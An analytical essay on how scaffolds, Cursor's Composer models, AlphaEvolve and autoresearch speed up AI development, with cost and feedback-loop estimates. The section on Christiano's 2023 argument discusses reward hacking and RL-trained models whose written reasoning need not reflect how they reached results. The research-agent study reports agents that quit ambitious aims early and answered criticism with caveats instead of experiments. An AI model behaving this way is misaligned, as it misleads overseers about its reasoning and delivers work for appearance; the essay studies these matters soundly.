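The newer model scored 55 points higher in the same harness, and the better harness added about 36 points at maximum effort when the model stayed the same. But we can't divide the credit between model and software in those proportions, because how much the software helps depends on the model. Similar changes gave Sol only 25 points, though on a different set of games.

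The change of harness didn't give OpenAI's customers a new capability, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already used both settings. An outside scaffold might have a larger effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 inside the company's open-source harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The vendor was testing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation.

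Models have also begun to build such tools for themselves. In a separate test where ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. As models get better at this, scaffold companies have less to sell.

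### How much scaffolds are worth

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the scaffold. If *P*(*C*) is the score of a plain model trained with compute *C*, and *S*(*C*) is its score with the scaffold, the gain *g* is the number for which

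*P*(*g* × *C*) = *S*(*C*).

Suppose ten times as much training compute raises a score by 10 points, and a scaffold raises it by 7. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the scaffold raises the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results, without running new experiments, to estimate how much extra training compute would match the gain from each technique. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The survey covered prompting, tools and ways of choosing among answers as well as scaffolds. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, in which a fourfold gain in training efficiency equals half a year of progress, a fivefold gain would equal about seven months and a twentyfold gain about thirteen. But these figures apply only to the tasks on which a technique works,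 and the estimates are from 2023, before labs trained models extensively to reason and use tools.

In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied newer scaffolds using test results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so that saving equals roughly two years of progress. After accounting for cost and differences between tests, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

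These results depend heavily on the starting point. Most comparisons involve one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model has to take every action by writing Python code. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their tests to work well elsewhere. On one test, the same switch of scaffold helped some models and harmed others. A hundredfold saving could let a lab run far more experiments with AI agents, but it doesn't mean the best model can do anything new.

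METR found a much smaller effect when it compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with the leading commercial ones. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR then resampled the results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Anthropic's Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

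People who use these products may find that surprising. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post, credits Claude Code and Codex with much of the recent improvement in what AI can do in practice. METR's experiment doesn't rule this out, because its agents work alone, whereas people usually check on Claude Code and Codex during a task. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user.

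The two sets of results are compatible if a decent scaffold helps a lot and a more elaborate one adds much less. In that case, a company that improves on a poor scaffold can make a capability available months earlier, but leading labs already have decent scaffolds for their main products. An outsider is more likely to find large gains on tasks the labs have neglected.

Labs have another advantage, since they can train a model inside the scaffold they plan to sell it with. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this could explain why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one test, although their data can't confirm it. If they are right, independent scaffolds may work worse with each new model. That gives a successful scaffold company a reason to start training models itself, as the coding company Cursor did.

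### Whether better scaffolds make AI safer

Even if scaffolds do accelerate AI, some people have argued that this could reduce the danger. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) mainly defends publishing test results, including details of how the tested agents worked. Critics at the time worried that this would help people build better agents. Christiano thought better agents might be good for safety, for two reasons.

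The first is that people can read what such an agent does, because it breaks a job into steps a human would understand and passes text between them. If better scaffolds let us reach a given level of capability with weaker models, less of the work happens inside a model that nobody can inspect. Christiano thought this would make deception by the model less likely and oversight easier.

The second is that neglecting agents could lead to a sudden jump later. In 2023, companies were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, a small extra investment could one day make existing models much more capable, perhaps when those models were already dangerous. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through work on agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he considered anything from zero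 to 0.9 days reasonable.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more valuable time will be later. If speeding up by one day now gives back *r* days, and each of those is worth *v* of today's days, the trade is worthwhile when

*r* × *v* > 1.

If *r* is 0.5, the trade is favourable only if a later day is worth more than twice as much as a day now. Christiano thought it would be worth about twice as much for technical safety research, and more than that for policy, because governments react to what AI can visibly do. By his estimates, then, the trade was between break-even and favourable. He said he was ambivalent about improving agents and would "strongly discourage" anyone from doing it as a way of making AI safer, since other researchers would make the improvements anyway.

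In the comments on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Oliver Habryka objected to the first argument. He expected developers to train agents end to end with RL in complicated environments, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. He also doubted that dividing a task into readable parts improved performance much. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences". Another commenter pointed to Voyager, a scaffold that played Minecraft fairly well, and predicted that scaffolds would often work before anyone had trained a model for the task. Habryka granted the example but thought OpenAI would mostly just use RL.

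Habryka was right about the training, since labs now rely heavily on RL in complicated environments and it has made a large difference. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from late 2024, explains why this weakens Christiano's case. Its author agrees that chaining models that only imitate human text is relatively safe. But when training rewards a model for the final result, its written reasoning no longer has to reflect how it reached that result.

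Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as humans before reward hacking became a serious problem. That premise looks wrong now too, since reward hacking is already a top concern for people who build training environments.

His expectation that models would rely more and more on written reasoning and tools has held up much better. GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its high reasoning setting and 52.9% at the next one up, and Land's programs solved puzzles that no other kind of attempt could. But the reasoning is not always readable. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games are in its own shorthand, which a patient person can decode, while the Provider Adapter's best results depend on private reasoning that outsiders can't see. Dividing the puzzle into stages made Land's system worse, which also supports Habryka's doubts about readable parts.

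The argument about a later jump depended on agents being neglected. One commenter objected that even then, early work on agents would teach people how to build better ones, which could also speed up later progress. Christiano acknowledged that others expected such momentum but thought the evidence was against it. He also noted that speeding up a field gives back less time when the field already gets a lot of investment, and that the amount could even be negative. Claude Code and Codex are now major products of leading labs, so agents are no longer neglected. By his reasoning, a company that improves general-purpose scaffolds today should expect to give back less than the half day he guessed in 2023.

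## Cursor: a coding tool that became a model developer

Cursor began as a code editor with a language model built in. Programmers could accept the model's suggestions as they typed, ask it about their code and, later, assign whole tasks to an agent. Cursor supplied the editor and the scaffold but used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Four years later, the company was training its own models and belonged to SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok.

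### Growth on other companies' models

Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, was founded in 2022. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts its annualised revenue at $65 million in November 2024 and $200 million in April 2025. Cursor's post *Series C and Scale* (2025), which announced $900 million in new funding, reported revenue of over $500 million by June 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that revenue reached $1 billion in November, when the company raised another $2.3 billion. The index site Amplifying puts revenue at about $4 billion in June 2026.

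This growth was expensive. Most software costs almost nothing to run for one more user, but Cursor had to pay a lab for each request. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and makes 500 requests that cost Cursor 5 cents each. Cursor loses $5 on that subscriber, and more on anyone who makes more requests. If it answers half the requests with its own model at 1 cent each, its bill falls from $25 to $15 and it makes a $5 profit.

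Cursor's actual finances followed a similar pattern. Sacra estimates that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, was slightly positive by April 2026. Sacra attributes this to Cursor's own Composer models and to sending requests to cheaper models. Individual accounts still lost money.

Cursor's suppliers were becoming its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Code and OpenAI launched Codex, which do much the same job as Cursor's agent. A lab pays only the running costs when its coding product uses its own model, while Cursor paid the lab's full price for the same model. The lab could also raise that price or stop selling Cursor the model. Cursor could protect itself against all of this with its own model, even one slightly worse than the best.

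### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model the company released in March 2026. Cursor started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and first trained it further on text that was mostly code. To check that this stage was worthwhile, the team trained three versions of a smaller model with different amounts of this training, then gave each the same RL. Versions that had learned to predict Cursor's own code better also did better in RL.

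The team then trained Composer 2 with RL on a large set of coding tasks. During training, the model used the same tools as Cursor's customers, connected to a copy of the company's servers. The tasks ran on the platform that already ran agents for customers, so Cursor had built part of its training system while building its product.

Training rewarded good style and clear communication as well as correct code, and penalised taking too long over easy requests. The team sometimes had to add rewards when the model picked up odd habits, such as leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments.

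The table shows percentage scores in Cursor's harness, with the developers' own figures in brackets. (For Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, the first figure comes from Claude Code.)

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
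| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

The 25-point gain over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench is large, but Cursor designed that test and trained the model in the same harness the test uses. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages, the gain is 8.6 points over Kimi K2.5's score in Cursor's harness but only 0.7 over the score Moonshot reported. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to use Cursor's tools. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, is at least 10.9 points on either comparison and is better evidence that the model became more skilled.

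Composer 2 also cost much less to run than models with similar scores. That mattered a great deal to Cursor, which was trying to reduce its bill for model calls.

### Users' edits as training material

Another advantage, according to Barber and Denain, is that companies like Cursor can turn user data into training tasks. Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to make a login page remember the visitor's language. The editor can record the original code, the request, the model's edit and what the programmer did next. If the programmer kept the edit, it was probably acceptable, and if they replaced it, their version shows what they wanted. The original code and the request can then become a task, and the final version can help grade new attempts at it.

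Vendors such as Mechanize pay engineers to invent training tasks, whereas Cursor's customers produce the raw material for training while doing their jobs. That material still needs processing, since people sometimes accept edits with hidden bugs or reject good ones because they have changed their minds. Much of the code is also confidential, so Cursor needs its customers' permission to train on it.

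The main text of *Composer 2 Technical Report* doesn't mention training on accepted or rejected edits. It says that Cursor chose its training tasks to reflect the most common uses of the product, and that CursorBench comes from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The typical CursorBench request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public tests, and the typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10.

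In one task, a programmer complains in a couple of lines that a job is marked as failed although its later attempts succeeded. The agent has to compare the code with records from the running service, ignore some unrelated warnings, and trace the fault to a tool that had mistranslated the code. Mechanize's founders said training environments left out this kind of vague request from a real customer, but Cursor could find examples within its own company.

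### The purchase by SpaceX

Training its own models made Cursor less dependent on the labs but left it short of computing power. In April 2026 it announced a partnership to train models in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, saying that the shortage was holding its systems back, according to the Brazilian report *Cursor vira Grok Build* (Exame, 2026). SpaceX had merged with xAI, the developer of Grok, two months earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* explains that the agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion. SpaceX chose to buy in June, paying in its own shares, and completed the purchase on 14 August.

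SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, according to Fortune (2026). PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), written before the purchase, also predicted that SpaceX would use Cursor's usage records, coding data and engineers to strengthen its "lagging Grok models". In June, SpaceX said that it had spent months training a model jointly with Cursor, and that the model would soon be available in both Cursor and SpaceX's own tool, Grok Build. Grok 4.5 appeared in both three weeks later and may be that model.

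A coding tool can also save money on model calls by using Grok 4.5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it costs $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. A job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $2.60 with Grok and $7.50 with Opus. These are the prices for outside customers, and SpaceX's own cost may be lower.

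### OpenAI's threat to leave

On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date. Cursor would receive no new models in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It noted that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own.

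A coding tool gives its owner a good opportunity to do this, because millions of requests and answers pass through it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to worry about Cursor's new owner even if Cursor had always kept to the contract. OpenAI also had a competing product. The research firm IDC wrote in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

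The threat was less serious for Cursor than it would have been a few years earlier. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share at 5%, though reports disagree about whether he meant customers or traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI never carried out the threat. On 12 November it temporarily extended Cursor's access, and on 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, as reported in Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Two days later the companies announced a new agreement that gives Grok Build the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and adds stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the price.

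OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI.

### What Cursor paid the labs

Most applications pay the labs too little to affect research, but Cursor may have been an exception. If its gross margin only became positive around April 2026, then at $1 billion in annual revenue it was spending roughly $1 billion a year to provide the service, mostly on model calls. Claude handled a large share of its usage.

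As an illustration, if Cursor paid Anthropic $800 million a year and Anthropic spent half of it running the models, the remaining $400 million would be a fifteenth of the $6 billion that Greenblatt guessed Anthropic spent in 2025. If research sped up in proportion to spending, Cursor's payments would have brought Anthropic's work forward by about 24 days a year.

Most of that money would probably have reached the labs without Cursor, because programmers could have used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or another editor that ran on the same models. If they would have spent 80% as much on those, the gain falls to about five days. That is still more than the two days in the earlier illustration for Mechanize, which assumed that no other supplier would have replaced it. Cursor could therefore have had a larger effect as a customer than Mechanize had as a supplier, even though Mechanize's tasks are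 used directly in training and Cursor's editor isn't.

Composer now handles some of the requests that Cursor used to send to the labs. Anthropic pays Cursor's new owner $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Clubic. That is $15 billion a year, several times Cursor's revenue.

### Whether every AI startup attracts investment

Thibodeau had heard people object to every AI startup because of the investment it attracts. They assume that one company's success leads investors to put more money into AI generally, and that some of it pays for frontier research.

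Both steps are plausible, but how much money gets through depends on the company. If a startup attracts an amount *I*, a share *n* of it would not otherwise have gone into AI, and a share *r* ends up in frontier research, then the extra money for research is

*I* × *n* × *r*.

Cursor raised $3.2 billion in the two funding rounds of 2025. Suppose that a tenth of this was new to AI, and that a quarter of that new money reached the labs' research because Cursor spent so much on model calls. Research would gain $80 million, or 0.4% of OpenAI's projected R&D compute bill for 2026. For a song generator that raised $30 million and spent little on the labs' models, the share new to AI might also be a tenth, but only 5% of that might reach the labs' research. Research would gain $150,000, over five hundred times less.

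The shares are guesses, but funding alone differs by more than a hundredfold. The calculation also overlaps with the one for payments, because a company that loses money on its subscribers pays for their model calls with its investors' money.

It leaves out how investors react to another company's success, which could matter more. Revenue growth from $65 million to $4 billion in under two years is strong evidence that people will pay for AI, and it may persuade investors to back the labs as well as other coding tools. Investors learn little from a small startup with ordinary growth. The lesson can also be discouraging, as in PitchBook's note on the SpaceX deal, subtitled "$60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis".

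A deal's price is also a poor measure of new investment. SpaceX paid for Cursor in shares, so the $60 billion did not directly fund any chip purchases. The access to Colossus that came with the deal probably matters more for Cursor's models.

The investment argument is therefore a reason to worry about the fastest-growing AI companies. For a startup with a few million dollars and a product for dentists, the effect is too small to determine whether the company should exist.

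### How much faster programmers work

The best-known experiment on coding tools suggested that Cursor made people slower. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and for those they mainly used Cursor with Claude models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

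That result is now out of date because the models have improved a great deal. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought these figures understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either didn't take part or held back the tasks where they expected it to help most.

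Studies of larger groups find more activity. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that AI tools were associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. But AI makes it easy to split work into more pull requests or to propose changes that nobody needs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

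Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else stayed the same, a 30% rise in output would mean coding had been about 36% of the work. Deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it would account for the rest. The calculation is rough, because activity isn't the same as speed, but the result is close to the 40% assumed earlier for AI research.

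Cursor adds less to research speed than AI tools do in total, because engineers at the leading labs have good alternatives, such as Codex at OpenAI and Claude Code at Anthropic. Suppose that coding is 40% of their work, that Cursor doubles their coding speed, and that the next-best tool makes it 1.9 times as fast. Projects would then go 1.25 times as fast with Cursor and 1.23 times as fast with the next-best tool. Even if every engineer at a lab used Cursor, the difference would save only about five days a year. Cursor may have mattered more before Codex and Claude Code existed.

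### From application to developer

In April 2025, a commenter on Thibodeau's post listed Cursor and the image generator Midjourney among companies that apply AI to a specific problem "without generally increasing capabilities". That was a fair description then, when Cursor was an editor that ran on other companies' models. Less than a year later, Cursor had trained a model that was nearly as good at programming as the best models.

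Composer 2 still didn't advance the frontier of capability. GPT-5.4 beat it on all three tests in the table, including Cursor's own, and Composer 2 was built on a model that was already public. Cursor succeeded in offering similar performance at a lower price. It also published a detailed account of its training and released some of the low-level code that makes training run faster on Nvidia's chips. Leading labs could learn something from these methods, though they probably knew much of this already.

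The purchase could change that, because it combined Cursor's coding data and engineers with far more compute. SpaceX said in its June statement that it wanted the Cursor team to help "advance our frontier AI capabilities". So far, Cursor seems mainly to have helped SpaceX catch up. According to Axios, SpaceX claimed that Grok 4.5 beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models on speed, price and performance, but not their largest and latest. If a later Grok takes the lead in programming, Cursor's work will have contributed directly to the frontier.

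## AlphaEvolve and autoresearch: tools that improve training code

Cursor makes programmers faster, but they still have to review the results and decide what to keep. Some tools leave that decision to an automatic test, so they can search through thousands of changes to a program without anyone watching. If the program trains AI models, a successful search makes training faster or better. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has sped up the training of Google's Gemini models. Autoresearch, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, lets anyone run a similar search on a small model.

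### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve is a scaffold around ordinary language models. The user gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a grader. The grader must be code that can run any new version of the program and score it.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how they used it on a kernel, a small program that runs directly on an AI chip and that training calls over and over. This kernel multiplies large tables of numbers. The tables are too big for the chip's fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. Small tiles waste time on moving data, and large ones don't fit. The best size depends on the shape of the tables and on details of the chip, and Google's experts had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule by repeating four steps:

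1. The scaffold picks an earlier version of the rule from a database, plus a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes a change, written as a piece of code to find and a piece to put in its place.
3. The scaffold makes the change and times the kernel on Google's chips.
4. The new version goes into the database with its score.

Good versions are more likely to be starting points for later ones, so improvements build up as they do in evolution. The database also keeps some versions because they are different from the others, since a search that always starts from the current best soon stops producing new ideas. A small, fast model made most of the proposals, and a larger one made fewer but better ones.

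AlphaEvolve works better when it builds on its earlier changes. When the researchers instead gave the model the same starting program every time, the search did clearly worse on both maths problems they tested. On one of the two, it also did worse with only a small model, so AlphaEvolve should improve as the models inside it do.

The kernel was a convenient target because tile size affects only the speed of the multiplication, not its result, so a bad proposal could waste time but couldn't corrupt Gemini. The researchers also excluded half of the table shapes from the search and used them to check that the final rule worked on shapes it hadn't been tuned for.

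### Why a 23% gain saved only 1%

By Google's own measurements, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time.

By Amdahl's law, if a part of the run takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

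*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, so its time falls by 18.7%. For this to save 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 5.3% of it. (The 1% is a rounded figure, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.)

The table compares this kernel with an imaginary one that takes up half the run.

| The part becomes | Time saved if it takes 5.3% of the run | Time saved if it takes 50% of the run |
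|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7% | 25% |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% | 45% |
| instantaneous | 5.3% | 50% |

Even a kernel that took no time to run would therefore have saved only 5.3%. When a company advertises a large speed-up of some component, we learn little about the effect on AI progress unless we also know how much time that component takes.

AlphaEvolve's kernel saved 1% of training time, which is about 22 hours on a 90-day run. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb for training efficiency, a saving that size would bring AI progress forward a single time, by a little over a day. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. Matching that would take about 109 separate 1% savings a year, or roughly two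 a week.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which keeps 0.7% of the company's computing power from sitting idle. This percentage is lower than the Gemini figure, but it is probably worth more because it applies to everything Google runs.

How much the kernel accelerated AI depends on when engineers would have found the same improvement. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve did in days what would have taken several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the blog post that announced the tool, says such work usually takes weeks. If engineers would have found the improvement six months later, AlphaEvolve gave Google the 1% saving for those six months and freed the engineers for other work. If they would never have beaten the existing rule, the gain from AlphaEvolve lasts as long as the kernel stays in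 use.

The gain also lasts longer than that of the ARC-AGI scaffolds, whose scores new models soon matched. A faster kernel keeps saving time with each new model, at least until Google changes its chips or the shapes of its matrices.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other results matter less than they seem to. It sped up one version of attention, a central operation in language models, by 32%, but in a model that Google was running for users, not training. It removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in a future Google chip, but other design software independently found the same unnecessary parts. Novikov and colleagues call the gains for AI development "moderate" and say each round of improvement takes months to feed back into AlphaEvolve.

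Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post published a year after the announcement, says Google now regularly uses the tool to design the next generation of chips. It also says the tool took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for what to keep in a chip's fast memory. The post doesn't give a new figure for Gemini's training time.

### Autoresearch: a hundred experiments a night

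Karpathy's autoresearch applies the same idea to a whole training program, about 630 lines of code that train a small language model on a single graphics chip. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, the user writes instructions in plain English about what to try and how. An AI agent then edits the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and checks its score on text not used in training. The agent keeps the change if the score improves. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else.

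Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 an hour, or nearly 100 in a night. It can change almost anything about the model, including its size, because every version gets the same amount of time. But a faster chip gets through more training in five minutes, so the best settings on one machine may not be the best on another.

The reported gains are hard to interpret. According to Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch*, Shopify chief executive Tobi Lütke ran the tool overnight on his own model and improved its score by 19%. A model that nobody has tuned is much easier to improve than one that specialists have worked on for years, so his result is weak evidence of what the tool could do for a leading lab.

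Agents have been tested more systematically on nanoGPT speedrunning, a competition to train a small model as fast as possible. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a large automated search by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human record they started from. This result is better evidence than one person's overnight run because many people had already competed to make the code fast. However, the model is still tiny compared with those that leading labs train.

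Gains on small models may not carry over to large ones, for several reasons. A five-minute test favours changes that help early in training, so the agent would discard a method that starts slowly but ends up better. With a hundred experiments scored on the same text, some changes will also look good by luck. If 5% of useless changes improve the score by chance, a night spent testing 100 useless changes would produce about five false discoveries.

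Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.5 each year for small models and by 2.5 for frontier models. Many of the most important improvements therefore helped mainly at large scale, where a search on one chip could not have found them. A lab can use a small-scale search to find candidates, but it still has to test them on larger models.

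### Compute, the choice of problem, and checking

Those larger tests are expensive. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a five-minute experiment on one chip costs 25 cents, and a night of them costs about $25. If a lab needs 1,000 chips for a day to find out whether a change helps a large model, each test costs $72,000, and a hundred cost $7.2 million. An agent that produces ten times as many ideas is of limited use if the lab can't afford to test them.

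Labs already spend most of their research compute on such tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Studies of how far extra labour, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of compute are inconclusive. If it mostly can't, automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Labs could learn more from the same chips, though, if better researchers can choose more informative experiments.

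AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals where an earlier Google system needed millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single one. That is plenty for timing a kernel but far too little to train a frontier model.

Somebody also has to choose a problem worth solving and specify it correctly. In AI research, which problems are worth solving is often the hardest thing to know. Specifying them can also be slow. According to AlphaEvolve's announcement, most of its maths experiments took hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using the tool for mathematics, describes many months of work to specify problems in a way that led to valid solutions. Both can be true, because a grader that runs may take an afternoon to write, while finding out that it rewards the wrong thing can take much longer, as the makers of RL environments also discovered.

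A new kernel is easy to check by timing it and comparing its output with the old version's. Checking a new model design is harder because its benefits may appear only after weeks of training. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new designs.

They also point out that some of this work can bring only limited gains. If a kernel already runs at half the chip's theoretical maximum, even the best search can at most double its speed. Other kinds of algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more, and tools that speed up those algorithms would matter much more in the long run.

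### From fixed targets to open questions

Models have improved quickly at tasks with a fixed target. In one Anthropic test, Claude tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Anthropic reports that the speedup Claude achieved rose from about 3x to about 52x within a year.

This is impressive, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its models anywhere near 52 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much waste the code started with, and a lab's real training code has already been tuned many times. If Claude worked on a part that took up 5.3% of a training run, like Gemini's kernel, making that part 3 times as fast would save 3.6% of the run. Making it 52 times as fast would save 5.2%, so a year of rapid progress on the test would add 1.6 percentage points to the saving.

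Research also includes questions for which nobody can write a grader in advance. To test how agents handle these, Kirgis and colleagues found two teams of AI researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credits for experiments, and internet access. The agent had to write its own paper on the question, which the original authors then reviewed as they would a conference submission.

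The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' ideas were often good, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had made or picked by hand, got negative results, and presented those as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also finished with hours left and less than half of their budget for model calls spent, although they could see that their papers fell short of their own standard.

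Over dozens of revisions, the agents asked AI reviewers for feedback. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of running the better experiment they needed.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or scaffold. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

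A lab doesn't need agents that can write a whole paper, though. An agent can still do the engineering if a researcher picks the question, notices when an approach has failed and tells the agent to start again. The people would then limit the pace of research, however fast the agents worked.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A 1% saving would matter far more if it led to another. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and speeds up their training, and better Gemini models make AlphaEvolve more effective. This is a feedback loop, but most feedback loops die down. This one will grow only if each improvement makes the next one easier by more than research gets harder over time.

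Cunningham and colleagues turn this question into a number. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Let *u* be the proportional increase in research effort that comes from using a model one point better. Progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or chips if

*r* × *u* × *k* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. This means that after each 1% improvement in algorithms, keeping the same pace of progress has taken about 1% more effort. *k* measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The estimate for *k* is 6.5, which implies that a one-point gain in capability takes algorithms about 15% better.

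These values give a threshold for *u* of 1/6.5, or about 15%. A model one point better has to add at least 15% to research effort, because research has become about that much harder in the meantime.

The best available figures fall short of this threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain.

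Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. These gains also cover only people's work, and research needs compute too, so total research effort must have grown by less.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the labs has the data to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they conclude that it wasn't happening yet.

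*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the same kind of loop and includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the better research it leads to. With AlphaEvolve that delay is months, because a faster kernel has to go into a training run, the run has to finish, and the new model has to replace the old one in the tool. A loop with a long delay can still grow, but it grows more slowly and people have more time to notice.

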